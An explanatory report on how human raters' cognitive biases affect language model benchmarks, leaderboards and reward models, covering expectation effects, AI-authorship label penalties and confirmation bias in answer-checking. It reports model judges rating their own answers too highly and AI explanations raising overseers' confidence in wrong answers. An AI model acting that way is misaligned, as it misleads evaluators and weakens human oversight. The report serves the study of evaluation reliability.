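# Cognitive biases of human raters and their effect on language model benchmarks

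## What do human raters contribute to a model's score, and when does a bias matter?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. Many of these scores depend on human raters (also called annotators), who label, score or compare material for the evaluation, and the raters' mistakes carry over into the final score. Some mistakes are slips that average out once enough people have done the work. Others come from cognitive biases, which *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes as systematic errors in judgement, usually caused by a mental short cut. Psychologists have named more than 180 of them. The ones most relevant to benchmarks involve what a rater already believes, how a rater sums up a long exchange, and what a rater remembers of it. Whether any of them distorts a score depends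 on the rater's task and on how the ratings were turned into a score.

### Three jobs and the scores they produce

Raters first contribute to a benchmark by labelling its test items, which means deciding the right answer to each one, such as whether a comment counts as hate speech or what year a town was founded. Several people often label the same item, and the benchmark's makers keep the majority's answer. Researchers sometimes call such a label "silver" and reserve "gold" for labels from experts (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026, *Data Annotation as Measurement*). Either kind can serve as the gold standard, the set of labels that count as correct when a model is scored.

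The simplest score is then accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. Many benchmarks instead use F1, the harmonic mean of two proportions P and R, calculated as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is low if either proportion is low. In classification, P is precision, the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, and R is recall, the share of items that should have been flagged that the model did flag. In SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the two proportions are the share of all questions the model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. A model that attempts 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right has proportions of 0.60 and 0.75, and an F1 of about 0.67.

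Raters affect such a test in ways that have little to do with the models. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 of the original 4,326 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They suspect that clusters like this often came from a single rater. They also replaced exact numerical answers in the key with acceptable ranges, which alone raised the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

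In the second job, raters score an answer or a whole conversation on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and the model's score is the mean of their marks. In the third, they choose the better of two answers, which is called a pairwise preference, and the model's score is a win rate. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), professionals compared models' work with that of human experts on tasks from their own industries. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of cases. That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a different rule for ties would give a different number from the same votes. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers and vote, converts these choices into points and uses them to build leaderboards. The Chinese news site IT之家 notes in its weekly digest of those rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), that anonymous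 votes reflect what users like and are not an absolute test of ability.

Preferences have a second use, in training. Developers fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the language model to earn high marks from it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

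P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does not distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for, say, length, so a consistent bias in those choices becomes part of the reward.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A simple model makes it easier to tell harmless errors from harmful ones. Suppose that

observed rating = quality + rater severity + bias specific to the system + noise.

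Quality is what the benchmark's makers want to measure. Severity is how strict or lenient a rater is with everything, and it is negative for a strict rater. System-specific bias is anything other than quality that raises or lowers the ratings of a particular model. Noise is the rest, and there is a lot of it. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again after a short interval. Users were more consistent about items they found very good or very bad than about items in the middle.

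Now take two systems with true means of 3.6 and 3.4, and let the same raters score both.

| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Every rater strict by half a point (severity −0.5) | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a bias of +0.3 for B alone | 3.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |

Strictness lowers both scores and leaves the gap alone. The bias is smaller than the severity, but it reverses the order.

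Hiring more raters does not remove the bias, and it makes the wrong ranking look more secure. If single ratings scatter independently around their mean with a standard deviation of one point, then with 100 ratings per system, noise still puts A ahead about one time in four despite the bias. With 10,000 ratings per system, this practically never happens, because the noise averages out, leaving the bias. The error is systematic, meaning that it pushes in one direction, so more data only measures the sum of quality and bias more precisely.

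Rater severity is harmless only when it affects every system equally and only the order of the systems matters. If one group of raters scored A and a more lenient group scored B, the difference in leniency would change the gap between the scores just as a bias for B would. Severity also matters when someone uses the level of a score. For example, a company that releases any model with a mean above 3.5 would hold back system A, at 3.1, because A's raters were strict. Kishore (2026) makes the same distinction in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, which is a statistical method for splitting the variation in ratings by source. Errors that reorder the items damage any use of the scores, while errors that shift all the scores together damage only uses that depend on absolute levels.

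Pairwise choices remove the severity problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one must both pick a winner. In Lambert's formula, adding the same constant to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged, but a bias towards one system shifts them. If A leads B by 0.2 on the formula's scale, A should win about 55% of comparisons. A bias of 0.3 towards B cuts this to 47.5%, so B wins more often than A.

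Measurement specialists use more careful versions of the additive model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the many-facet Rasch model to hate speech ratings. In this model, the log-odds that a rater chooses one category over the next one down equal the comment's hatefulness minus the difficulty of the survey question, the severity of the rater and a threshold for the category. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits nearly the same equation to ratings of summaries, separately for human and model raters. Such models can correct for strict raters, but in their basic form they have no term for a bias that all raters share towards one system. If all raters overrate system B by the same amount, the fitted quality of B will be too high.

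### Why agreement between raters is weak protection

Researchers usually vouch for their raters by reporting inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often different people give the same item the same label or score. Raw percentages flatter, because people who mostly give the same answer will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out,

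κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each accept 90% of answers, and their verdicts match on 90% of items. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, and can be used with more than two raters, numerical scales and missing ratings.

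All these statistics compare raters with one another. In the additive model, a bias that every rater shares shifts all their ratings of system B by the same amount, so the differences between raters don't change. Agreement can even rise, because the shared bias may widen the gap between the systems' ratings and make the raters look better at distinguishing them. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can share a bias because they misread a concept in the same way, make the same flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction identically.

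Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested the consequences by simulation. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested the network on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the coders' errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels, so the usual test against human labels underestimated its accuracy. When the coders overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, which could inflate its score against the corrupted labels. With a very strong link between the data and the true labels, this inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a weak link, it could begin above 0.8, a level that many computational linguists took as a guarantee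 of good data.

Kishore gives a newer example, also with artificial data, in which model raters scored 120 short texts by language learners. Kishore made the model raters, but not the simulated human raters, give higher scores to longer texts. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly (alpha between .91 and .94), and the combined model score correlated .88 with the simulated human mean. None of the agreement checks revealed the length bias. A regression on text length did, but that test is only useful to someone who already suspects that length affects the scores.

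The best example from real raters is SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021), a benchmark of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, scored every summary. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found both panels reliable by the usual standards. A single crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the correlation between the experts' average and the crowd's average was only 0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality being rated. Which system wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores varied with the source article instead. A benchmark maker who hired only the crowd would have seen good agreement among raters but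 learned almost nothing about which system was better.

There is too little evidence to attribute this to a particular cognitive bias. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, and Narayanan could not identify the cause. The comparison doesn't prove the experts right, but it does show that a panel can consistently judge the wrong thing.

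### Why people are still the reference

Language models can now do all three rating jobs for very little money, but developers still pay people, partly because they need human verdicts to find out whether a model judge is any good. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a typical check. It uses a small Gemini model to compare AI work with expert work, and the model's decisions matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three model judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but that agreement could reflect shared flaws.

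For some questions, human raters also have no substitute, even in principle. If a benchmark is supposed to report which answers people prefer, it has to measure people's preferences. Some labels require expertise, and Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, give medical images as an example. They argue for designing annotation tasks better rather than removing the annotators.

Human ratings are still not a safe standard. James notes that models are often more consistent than people, and that human annotations can no longer be treated as an unquestioned gold standard. When a developer checks a model judge against human ratings, the result also reflects the peculiarities of those raters. Narayanan's largest model judge correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the SummEval experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers, so whether the judge looks valid or useless depends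 on which group the developer uses.

### Where belief, summing-up and memory come in

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. A rater may already hold a belief before seeing the material, perhaps because of a model's name or a label that someone has suggested, and then read the material in light of it. Evaluators try to prevent this by blinding, or hiding which model produced an answer, but the answer itself can still reveal the model. The GDPval team removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

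The peak-end rule is the finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending. It would apply when a rater must give a single score to a conversation of many messages and replies after finishing it. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from other fields.

A recall effect is an error caused by judging from memory of what the rater saw, chose or did. It too occurs mainly after the rater has seen the material, but it can start midway through a comparison, once the first answer has scrolled off the screen.

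Each of these could end up in any of the error terms of the additive model. Random forgetting adds noise. If all systems' conversations tend to end equally well, a rater who overweights endings may have little effect on the ranking, but a system that usually ends with an apology would be marked down each time. Beliefs about a named model concern one system from the start, so they can bias its ratings even if it has no such habit, and raters who have all heard the same things about it will tend to err in the same direction.

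## Do raters judge a model by what they were told about it?

A rater who has heard that a model is the best on the market may rate it higher just because of that. This is an expectation effect, a shift in a rating caused by what the rater heard or believed about the model beforehand. Experiments have found this effect when raters know, or think they know, where the material came from, but its size varies a lot, and several careful experiments found no effect. Most of these experiments also differ from the blind side-by-side votes behind the best-known leaderboards, so their findings may not apply to those votes.

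### The same chatbot, described three ways

In July 2026, researchers published an experiment in which 162 people worked with a chatbot after reading a landing page about it. The chatbot ran on one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, with a weak, a middling and a strong model in each. The landing page either matched the model, oversold it as a stronger member of its family, or undersold it as a weaker one. Each of these groups had 54 people. They then did three tasks with the chatbot: reproducing a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit strings of letters. (One of the better answers, for CRTW, was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends".)

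The landing page changed people's opinions of the model before they had typed anything. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the oversold group rated their model 5.46 and the undersold group 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Most of that difference came from underselling. People who read that they had a weak model rated it 0.53 standard deviations lower than those who read an accurate description, while overselling raised ratings by only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

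The gap between the oversold and undersold groups' ratings narrowed as people used the models, but it did not close. Some of the narrowing may have come from people noticing how good their model was. The strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold group were using a weak model and two-thirds of the undersold group a strong one. Experience should therefore have brought the groups' ratings closer together, and if the landing page had no lasting influence, the undersold group's ratings should have ended up higher.

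Better models led to better finished work (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), while the effect of the description was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.14, p = 0.28). The description did change how people worked. Users who had been oversold the model tended to give short orders, while those who had been undersold it wrote longer messages that built on the chatbot's previous answer. These differences were clearest in the phrase-writing task. That task was the most open-ended of the three but always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of open-ended work from that of time spent with the chatbot.

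The researchers then asked what predicted how each person's impression changed between the start and end of the session. In this table, a coefficient of 0.50 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the predictor revised their impression upwards by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
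| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the person's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs reliably from zero, and all the others do. These results count against user ratings, but somewhat less than they appear to. One reason is that a person who reports that the model beat their expectations has nearly reported that their opinion of it rose, so a strong link between the two answers is unsurprising. The researchers reply that they asked the questions at different times and on different scales, and that confidence, which describes the person and not the model, also predicted the change in opinion.

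The other problem is the measure of quality, which came from a model judge, GPT-5. In a check on 54 pieces of work per task, its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters. The correlation was 0.48 for work done with Claude models and 0.18 for work done with GPT models, which is not distinguishable from zero. Noise in a measure weakens its correlations, so the near-zero coefficients don't prove that people ignored quality. Still, the judge's scores separated strong models from weak ones, so they contained some information.

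The researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. The main result before use (p = 0.0009) would still be significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons in that set, but the oversold group's higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after such a correction.

### From a named chatbot to a blind vote

The researchers conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure how expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model. This is a reasonable worry for a satisfaction survey or a rating button inside a named product, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to leaderboards.

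Each participant in the experiment had one model with a name and a description. On Arena and similar sites, voters see two answers and learn the models' names only after voting. Reputation can bias a vote there only if the voter recognises a model from its style and their beliefs about it are strong enough to affect a choice between two answers they can both see. The experiment tested neither condition. The paper leaves open how much protection blinding gives when people can guess a model's identity from its output.

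The size of the problem depends on how many voters recognise a model. In the earlier worked example, system A won 55% of comparisons on quality, and a bias of 0.3 towards B cut this to 47.5%. If only voters who recognise B have this bias, and they are one in five, A still wins about 53.5%. About two-thirds of voters would have to recognise B for the two systems to tie. Fewer would be enough to erase a smaller lead, and many neighbouring models on a leaderboard are separated by less than A's original lead.

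The "at least as much" claim has another weakness. The coefficients in the table describe how much people's impressions changed during a session, but a ranking depends on their final impressions, which could reflect a model's real ability even if the changes did not.

*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the basic effect. Its two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, used short statements to raise or lower expectations of a source. Both people and language models rated equally good suggestions higher when they expected more of the source, and the distortion grew as the gap between expectation and actual performance widened.

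Leaderboard makers would most like to know whether human raters judge the same answer differently when it carries a rival model's name. Two tests close to this used model judges, and their results differ. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), labels raised Gemini's preference for text under Claude's name from 11% to 51%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight model judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the generators' names. The judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions too high when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced this by only 0.09. Neither result can stand in for tests on people, who hear about which models are good from other sources.

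### What an AI label does to identical text

Far more experiments with human raters have compared AI and human author labels. They change only a text's stated author, so any difference in the ratings comes from the label.

The study closest to a benchmark is *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), which used pairwise preferences. Haverals and Martin took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which version better fitted the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's version was labelled as human and Queneau's as AI. The 13.7 percentage point difference between true and swapped labels is fairly small by the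 usual conventions (Cohen's h = 0.28).

It is large enough to change who wins, though. On the scale of the reward-model formula, GPT-4 led by about 0.21 in the blind condition and trailed by 0.09 under true labels, so the labels cost it about 0.30. These are almost exactly the invented numbers of the worked example. (The 47.8% is itself too close to half to count as a defeat, but the lead had gone.)

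Some of this effect may be respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau. The effect persisted when Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels, but they used only model judges for that test. There is also weak evidence, from a small number of people, that labels matter less when raters can check the work. One of the styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. The human label did not help this text, which 6 of 33 people chose under that label and 12 of 31 chose under the true one.

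The largest body of evidence on ratings is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report sixteen experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 participants. An AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to a Michigan Ross summary, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In one experiment, the label lowered readers' enjoyment of short prose from 5.01 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale when the story was in the third person, and from 5.32 to 4.89 when it was in the first. Nothing the team tried reliably removed the penalty, including giving the AI a name and a personality and describing it as a tool used by a person. The penalty applied even to prize-winning stories by human authors. Readers who thought an AI was involved found the work less authentic, and this accounted for the lower ratings in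 every experiment that measured it. The data run from March 2023 to June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

Some newer experiments found no such penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people a very short story by Claude, credited to a human writer, to Claude, or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human credit, 4.52 with the Claude credit and 4.37 with no credit, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the rating with the Claude credit was still about 4% lower than with the human credit, not far from the 6.2% in the larger project. The sample was too small to distinguish a penalty of this size from zero, so the two results are compatible. If there is a penalty for AI, it is odd that the story was rated lowest when no author was named.

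The labels in this experiment changed how long readers thought the story had taken to write, from six minutes for the AI to 148 for the "human". People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label, while the label made little difference to enthusiasts. The average penalty for the AI label therefore depends on who the raters are, and there may be none in a benchmark that recruits people who like chatbots.

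A label can also have no effect because many readers miss it. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition, with or without a note below it naming ChatGPT as the author. The note's effects on trust, interest and other ratings ranged from −0.03 to 0.14 standard deviations, and none was reliable. Only 41.5% of those given the note noticed it, so the study is a weak test of how people rate text they believe an AI wrote.

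Inattention can't explain every null result. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy. Among those who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert, 92% believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on how much it changed their views. By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted the same information more when it had a human label, and their eye-tracking data suggest that readers used the label as a shortcut.

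The effect is easier to find when people care partly about who wrote the text, as with a story or a kind word. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI replies seemed more empathic and supportive when people thought a human had written them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* varied the real and stated sources of replies separately, using a chatbot and physicians. The chatbot's replies were rated more empathic than the physicians' (3.25 against 2.60), and replies were also rated higher when people believed a physician had written them. Both effects were large and additive, so chatbot replies attributed to a physician scored highest.

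This is the additive model of quality plus bias, observed in real ratings. Its effect on a benchmark depends on what is being compared. If the benchmark compares only AI models and raters dislike AI in general, the penalty works like rater severity and can leave the ranking unchanged. When a benchmark compares AI work with human work, as GDPval does, the penalty applies only to the AI work. GDPval's graders were blinded, but any who recognised a model by its style could still have applied the penalty.

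### When a belief about ability is part of the job

In some tasks, raters have good reason to consider what a system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models on people's preferences. For example, a rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one taking a quick route along a cliff and the other a slow route inland. The quick route is better if the car drives perfectly, but if it drives clumsily, a rater who rewards that route is training the car to drive where it could fall off the cliff.

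They therefore propose that a rater's choice depends on how the rater expects the car to behave. In simplified form,

P(prefer clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(A₁ − A₂)),

where A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions in each clip are if the car then drives as the rater imagines it will, and α sets how consistently the rater picks the better one. It has the same shape as the reward-model formula, but the scores now contain a belief about the driver.

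To test whether people do this, the team first showed some participants a video of the simulated car driving well, showed others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and gave a control group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

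The evidence is a little fragile. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the team randomly dropped eight more to get three groups of 46. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, so the result depends on the difference between two groups that watched opposite videos, and a real rater might never see either video.

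It also isn't clear that the raters made a mistake, since the instructions said their choices would help improve the car, and caution after watching it crash seems sensible. Dandekar and colleagues used artificial raters in a small grid world with cliffs to test how a rater's beliefs about an agent affect its training. When half of the agent's moves were random, training on preferences from a rater who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 with a rater who assumed perfect control. But when 10% of moves were random, the rater who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better agent (3.11 against 1.47).

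If a benchmark is meant to measure which of two clips shows better driving, the crash in an earlier video is irrelevant, and a rater who takes it into account lets the car's reputation affect its score. The same vote can be useful for training but misleading as a measurement, which is a problem for anyone who collects preferences once and uses them for both.

### How an expectation feeds confirmation bias

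An expectation effect is a difference in ratings, whatever produced it. Confirmation bias is one way of producing it, but not the only one. Suppose a rater's final mark is a weighted average,

mark = w × expectation + (1 − w) × evidence.

If two raters start with the expectations from the landing-page experiment, 5.46 and 4.79, and both read the evidence as worth 5.0, then with w at 0.3 their marks are 5.14 and 4.94. The gap is narrower but remains, even though neither rater read the evidence selectively, because both gave some weight to what they had heard. That is a reasonable way to guess a model's general quality from a short trial, but a poor way to produce a benchmark score, because the score was supposed to be new evidence.

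Confirmation bias changes the evidence term. If the hopeful rater notices the good parts and reads the work as worth 5.2, while the sceptic notices the flaws and reads the same work as worth 4.8, their marks become 5.28 and 4.80. More than twice as much of the original gap survives. Final ratings alone can't show whether confirmation bias or a larger w is responsible, since both would give the same result. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what raters noticed, searched for or gave as reasons.

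The landing-page experiment offers a little evidence of this kind, and it counts against confirmation bias. People who expected a weak model put more effort into their messages, and in the phrase-writing task they were the most likely to say that the model had exceeded their expectations. If they had wanted to confirm that the model was bad, they could have written short instructions and given up quickly.

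The clearest sign that raters change their reasons to fit a label comes from model judges. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two passages under true and swapped labels. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the passage favored on that point changed 30% of the time, compared with 9% when both discussed clarity. One model praised GPT-4's attempt to avoid the letter "e" for leaving the letter out. The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so these may be justifications rather than the causes of the choice. The human participants gave only their choices, so it is unknown whether their reasons would have changed in the same way.

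## Do raters who check an answer look for reasons to accept it?

People who check a model's answer tend to become more confident in it, even when it is wrong. In the most direct experiment, people had about 20 minutes to research each answer on the web, and their confidence in the wrong answers rose. Confirmation bias is the obvious explanation, but some of the rise may come from ordinary trust in a model that was usually right, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. A rater's political opinions may also affect how true a statement seems, though the evidence on this is mixed.

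The psychologist Raymond Nickerson gave the standard account of confirmation bias in a 1998 review, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses his definition. The bias can affect what people search for, how they interpret what they find, and what they remember later.

A number puzzle from psychology isolates bias in how people search for evidence. Someone learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule, and tests guesses about the rule by proposing other triples. A person who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but it would also fit if the rule were just "rising numbers". Only a triple that the guess forbids, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal that the guess is too narrow. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this puzzle to look for the same bias in language models. A rater who checks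 an answer can likewise look for support or for evidence that the answer is wrong.

The other two routes can operate even when the rater searches well. A rater may find a web page that could support either answer and read it as support for the one already in mind. After 20 minutes of reading, the same rater may remember the pages that agreed with that answer better than the one that didn't. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reported that people show less of this bias when they have to consider the opposite possibility, and two of the experiments below use this idea.

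Researchers disagree about why people have this habit. Michel and Peters (2020) call the argumentative theory of reasoning one of the most influential explanations. According to this theory, people reason mainly to persuade others, so they are good at finding support for their own side and much more critical of other people's claims. If so, a rater would be a decent critic of a model's answer until they adopted it as their own view.

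### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues study scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, includes a question about the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", with two options that differed by a single word. Experts wrote the Lojban questions from scratch, and the team reworded the others so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

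For each question, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and moved the slider again. After that, they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without help from any other AI, and moved the slider a last time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

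A randomly chosen group also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check its answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of each disputed Lojban word. This group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without the suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The guided group did slightly but significantly worse in the first of two waves, but the difference disappeared in the second, which offered $15 for each correct answer. The suggestions may have been poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

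In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when people read it and rose again after they had researched it, whether it was right or wrong. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the total effect. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that 50% is 0 and 75% is about 1.10. Let x be the average rise in the log-odds of GPT-4's answer, from the first slider reading to the last, when the answer was right, and let y be the rise when it was wrong. For people without the suggestions, the first rise was 0.72 larger than the second, and the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average. Since three-quarters of GPT-4's answers were right,

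x − y = 0.72 and 0.75x − 0.25y = 1.17,

which gives x ≈ 1.98 and y ≈ 1.26. Somebody who began undecided would therefore finish about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one.

Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Many treated not finding evidence against the answer as evidence for it. One person, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

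### Bias, or sensible trust in a good source?

The raters' 78% confidence in wrong answers is no evidence of bias, because a person who did no research and simply trusted GPT-4's record would be 75% sure of every answer, including the wrong ones. However, the rise in their confidence in wrong answers during the research does need explaining.

Even that can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose a rater is 75% sure of an answer, and research has a 20% chance of exposing it if it is wrong and no chance of discrediting it if it is right. If nothing turns up, the rater should become slightly more confident:

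0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79.

If a rater is 75% confident in an answer and a search would expose 80% of errors, finding nothing would justify raising that confidence to 94%. Finding nothing is weaker evidence if the search was unlikely to expose an error, as was often the case here. Average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall, because finding an error lowers confidence much more than finding nothing raises it. With a search that exposes only 20% of errors, the average would drop from 75% to 63%.

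An average rise in confidence in wrong answers is therefore hard to defend as sound reasoning, although participants may have been slow to trust GPT-4. After reading its answer but before doing any research, those without suggestions had made only about a third of their eventual movement towards the correct answers. If they moved equally far for right and wrong answers at that stage, someone who began undecided would have been about 69% sure of GPT-4's answer, which is less than its record justified. Some of the later rise could then be delayed trust, as people who had found nothing decisive relied on the model's reputation. One participant described doing this with a legal question: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

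That would be deference, not selective reading. Excessive deference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Slider readings can't distinguish deference from selective reading, so Recchia and colleagues are right to be cautious and write that the model's answers "appeared to" induce confirmation bias. Participants also responded to the evidence, moving towards GPT-4's answer more when it was right. The difference of 0.72 is roughly a doubling of the odds.

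The trial also can't show what research alone would have done, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer. The team recruited ten more people who researched the same questions without it, and they averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. But the team did not assign them at random, and with so few people, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the trial, while two others scored 50% and 58%. It looks as though seeing GPT-4's answers moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own. If so, showing raters an answer would make their judgements more alike and raise their scores on the usual agreement statistics.

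*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports a better-controlled comparison on a different task. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and only about 60% of its verdicts were right.

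When the fact-checker was right, unaided raters were correct 71.3% of the time, and raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time. When the fact-checker was wrong, unaided raters were correct 61.5% of the time, and raters who saw all three did significantly worse. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%).

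Seeing the verdict alone did no statistically reliable harm either. If raters had only been deferring, the verdict alone should have misled them about as much as the full display did. The pattern better fits the second route, in which people interpret the evidence to suit a conclusion they already have. But the fact-checker may also have argued persuasively for its mistakes, and groups of about 72 people are too small to rule out a modest effect of the verdict alone. Practice did not protect raters. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, but a display with the verdict, reasoning and confidence score now lowered their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.

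### Arguments for both sides

Before their main trial, Recchia and colleagues tried a remedy similar to the one from 1984. They gave each of 192 people four questions from the same fields and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

| | Correct |
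|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model, without the arguments | 69% |
| People after talking to the model, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

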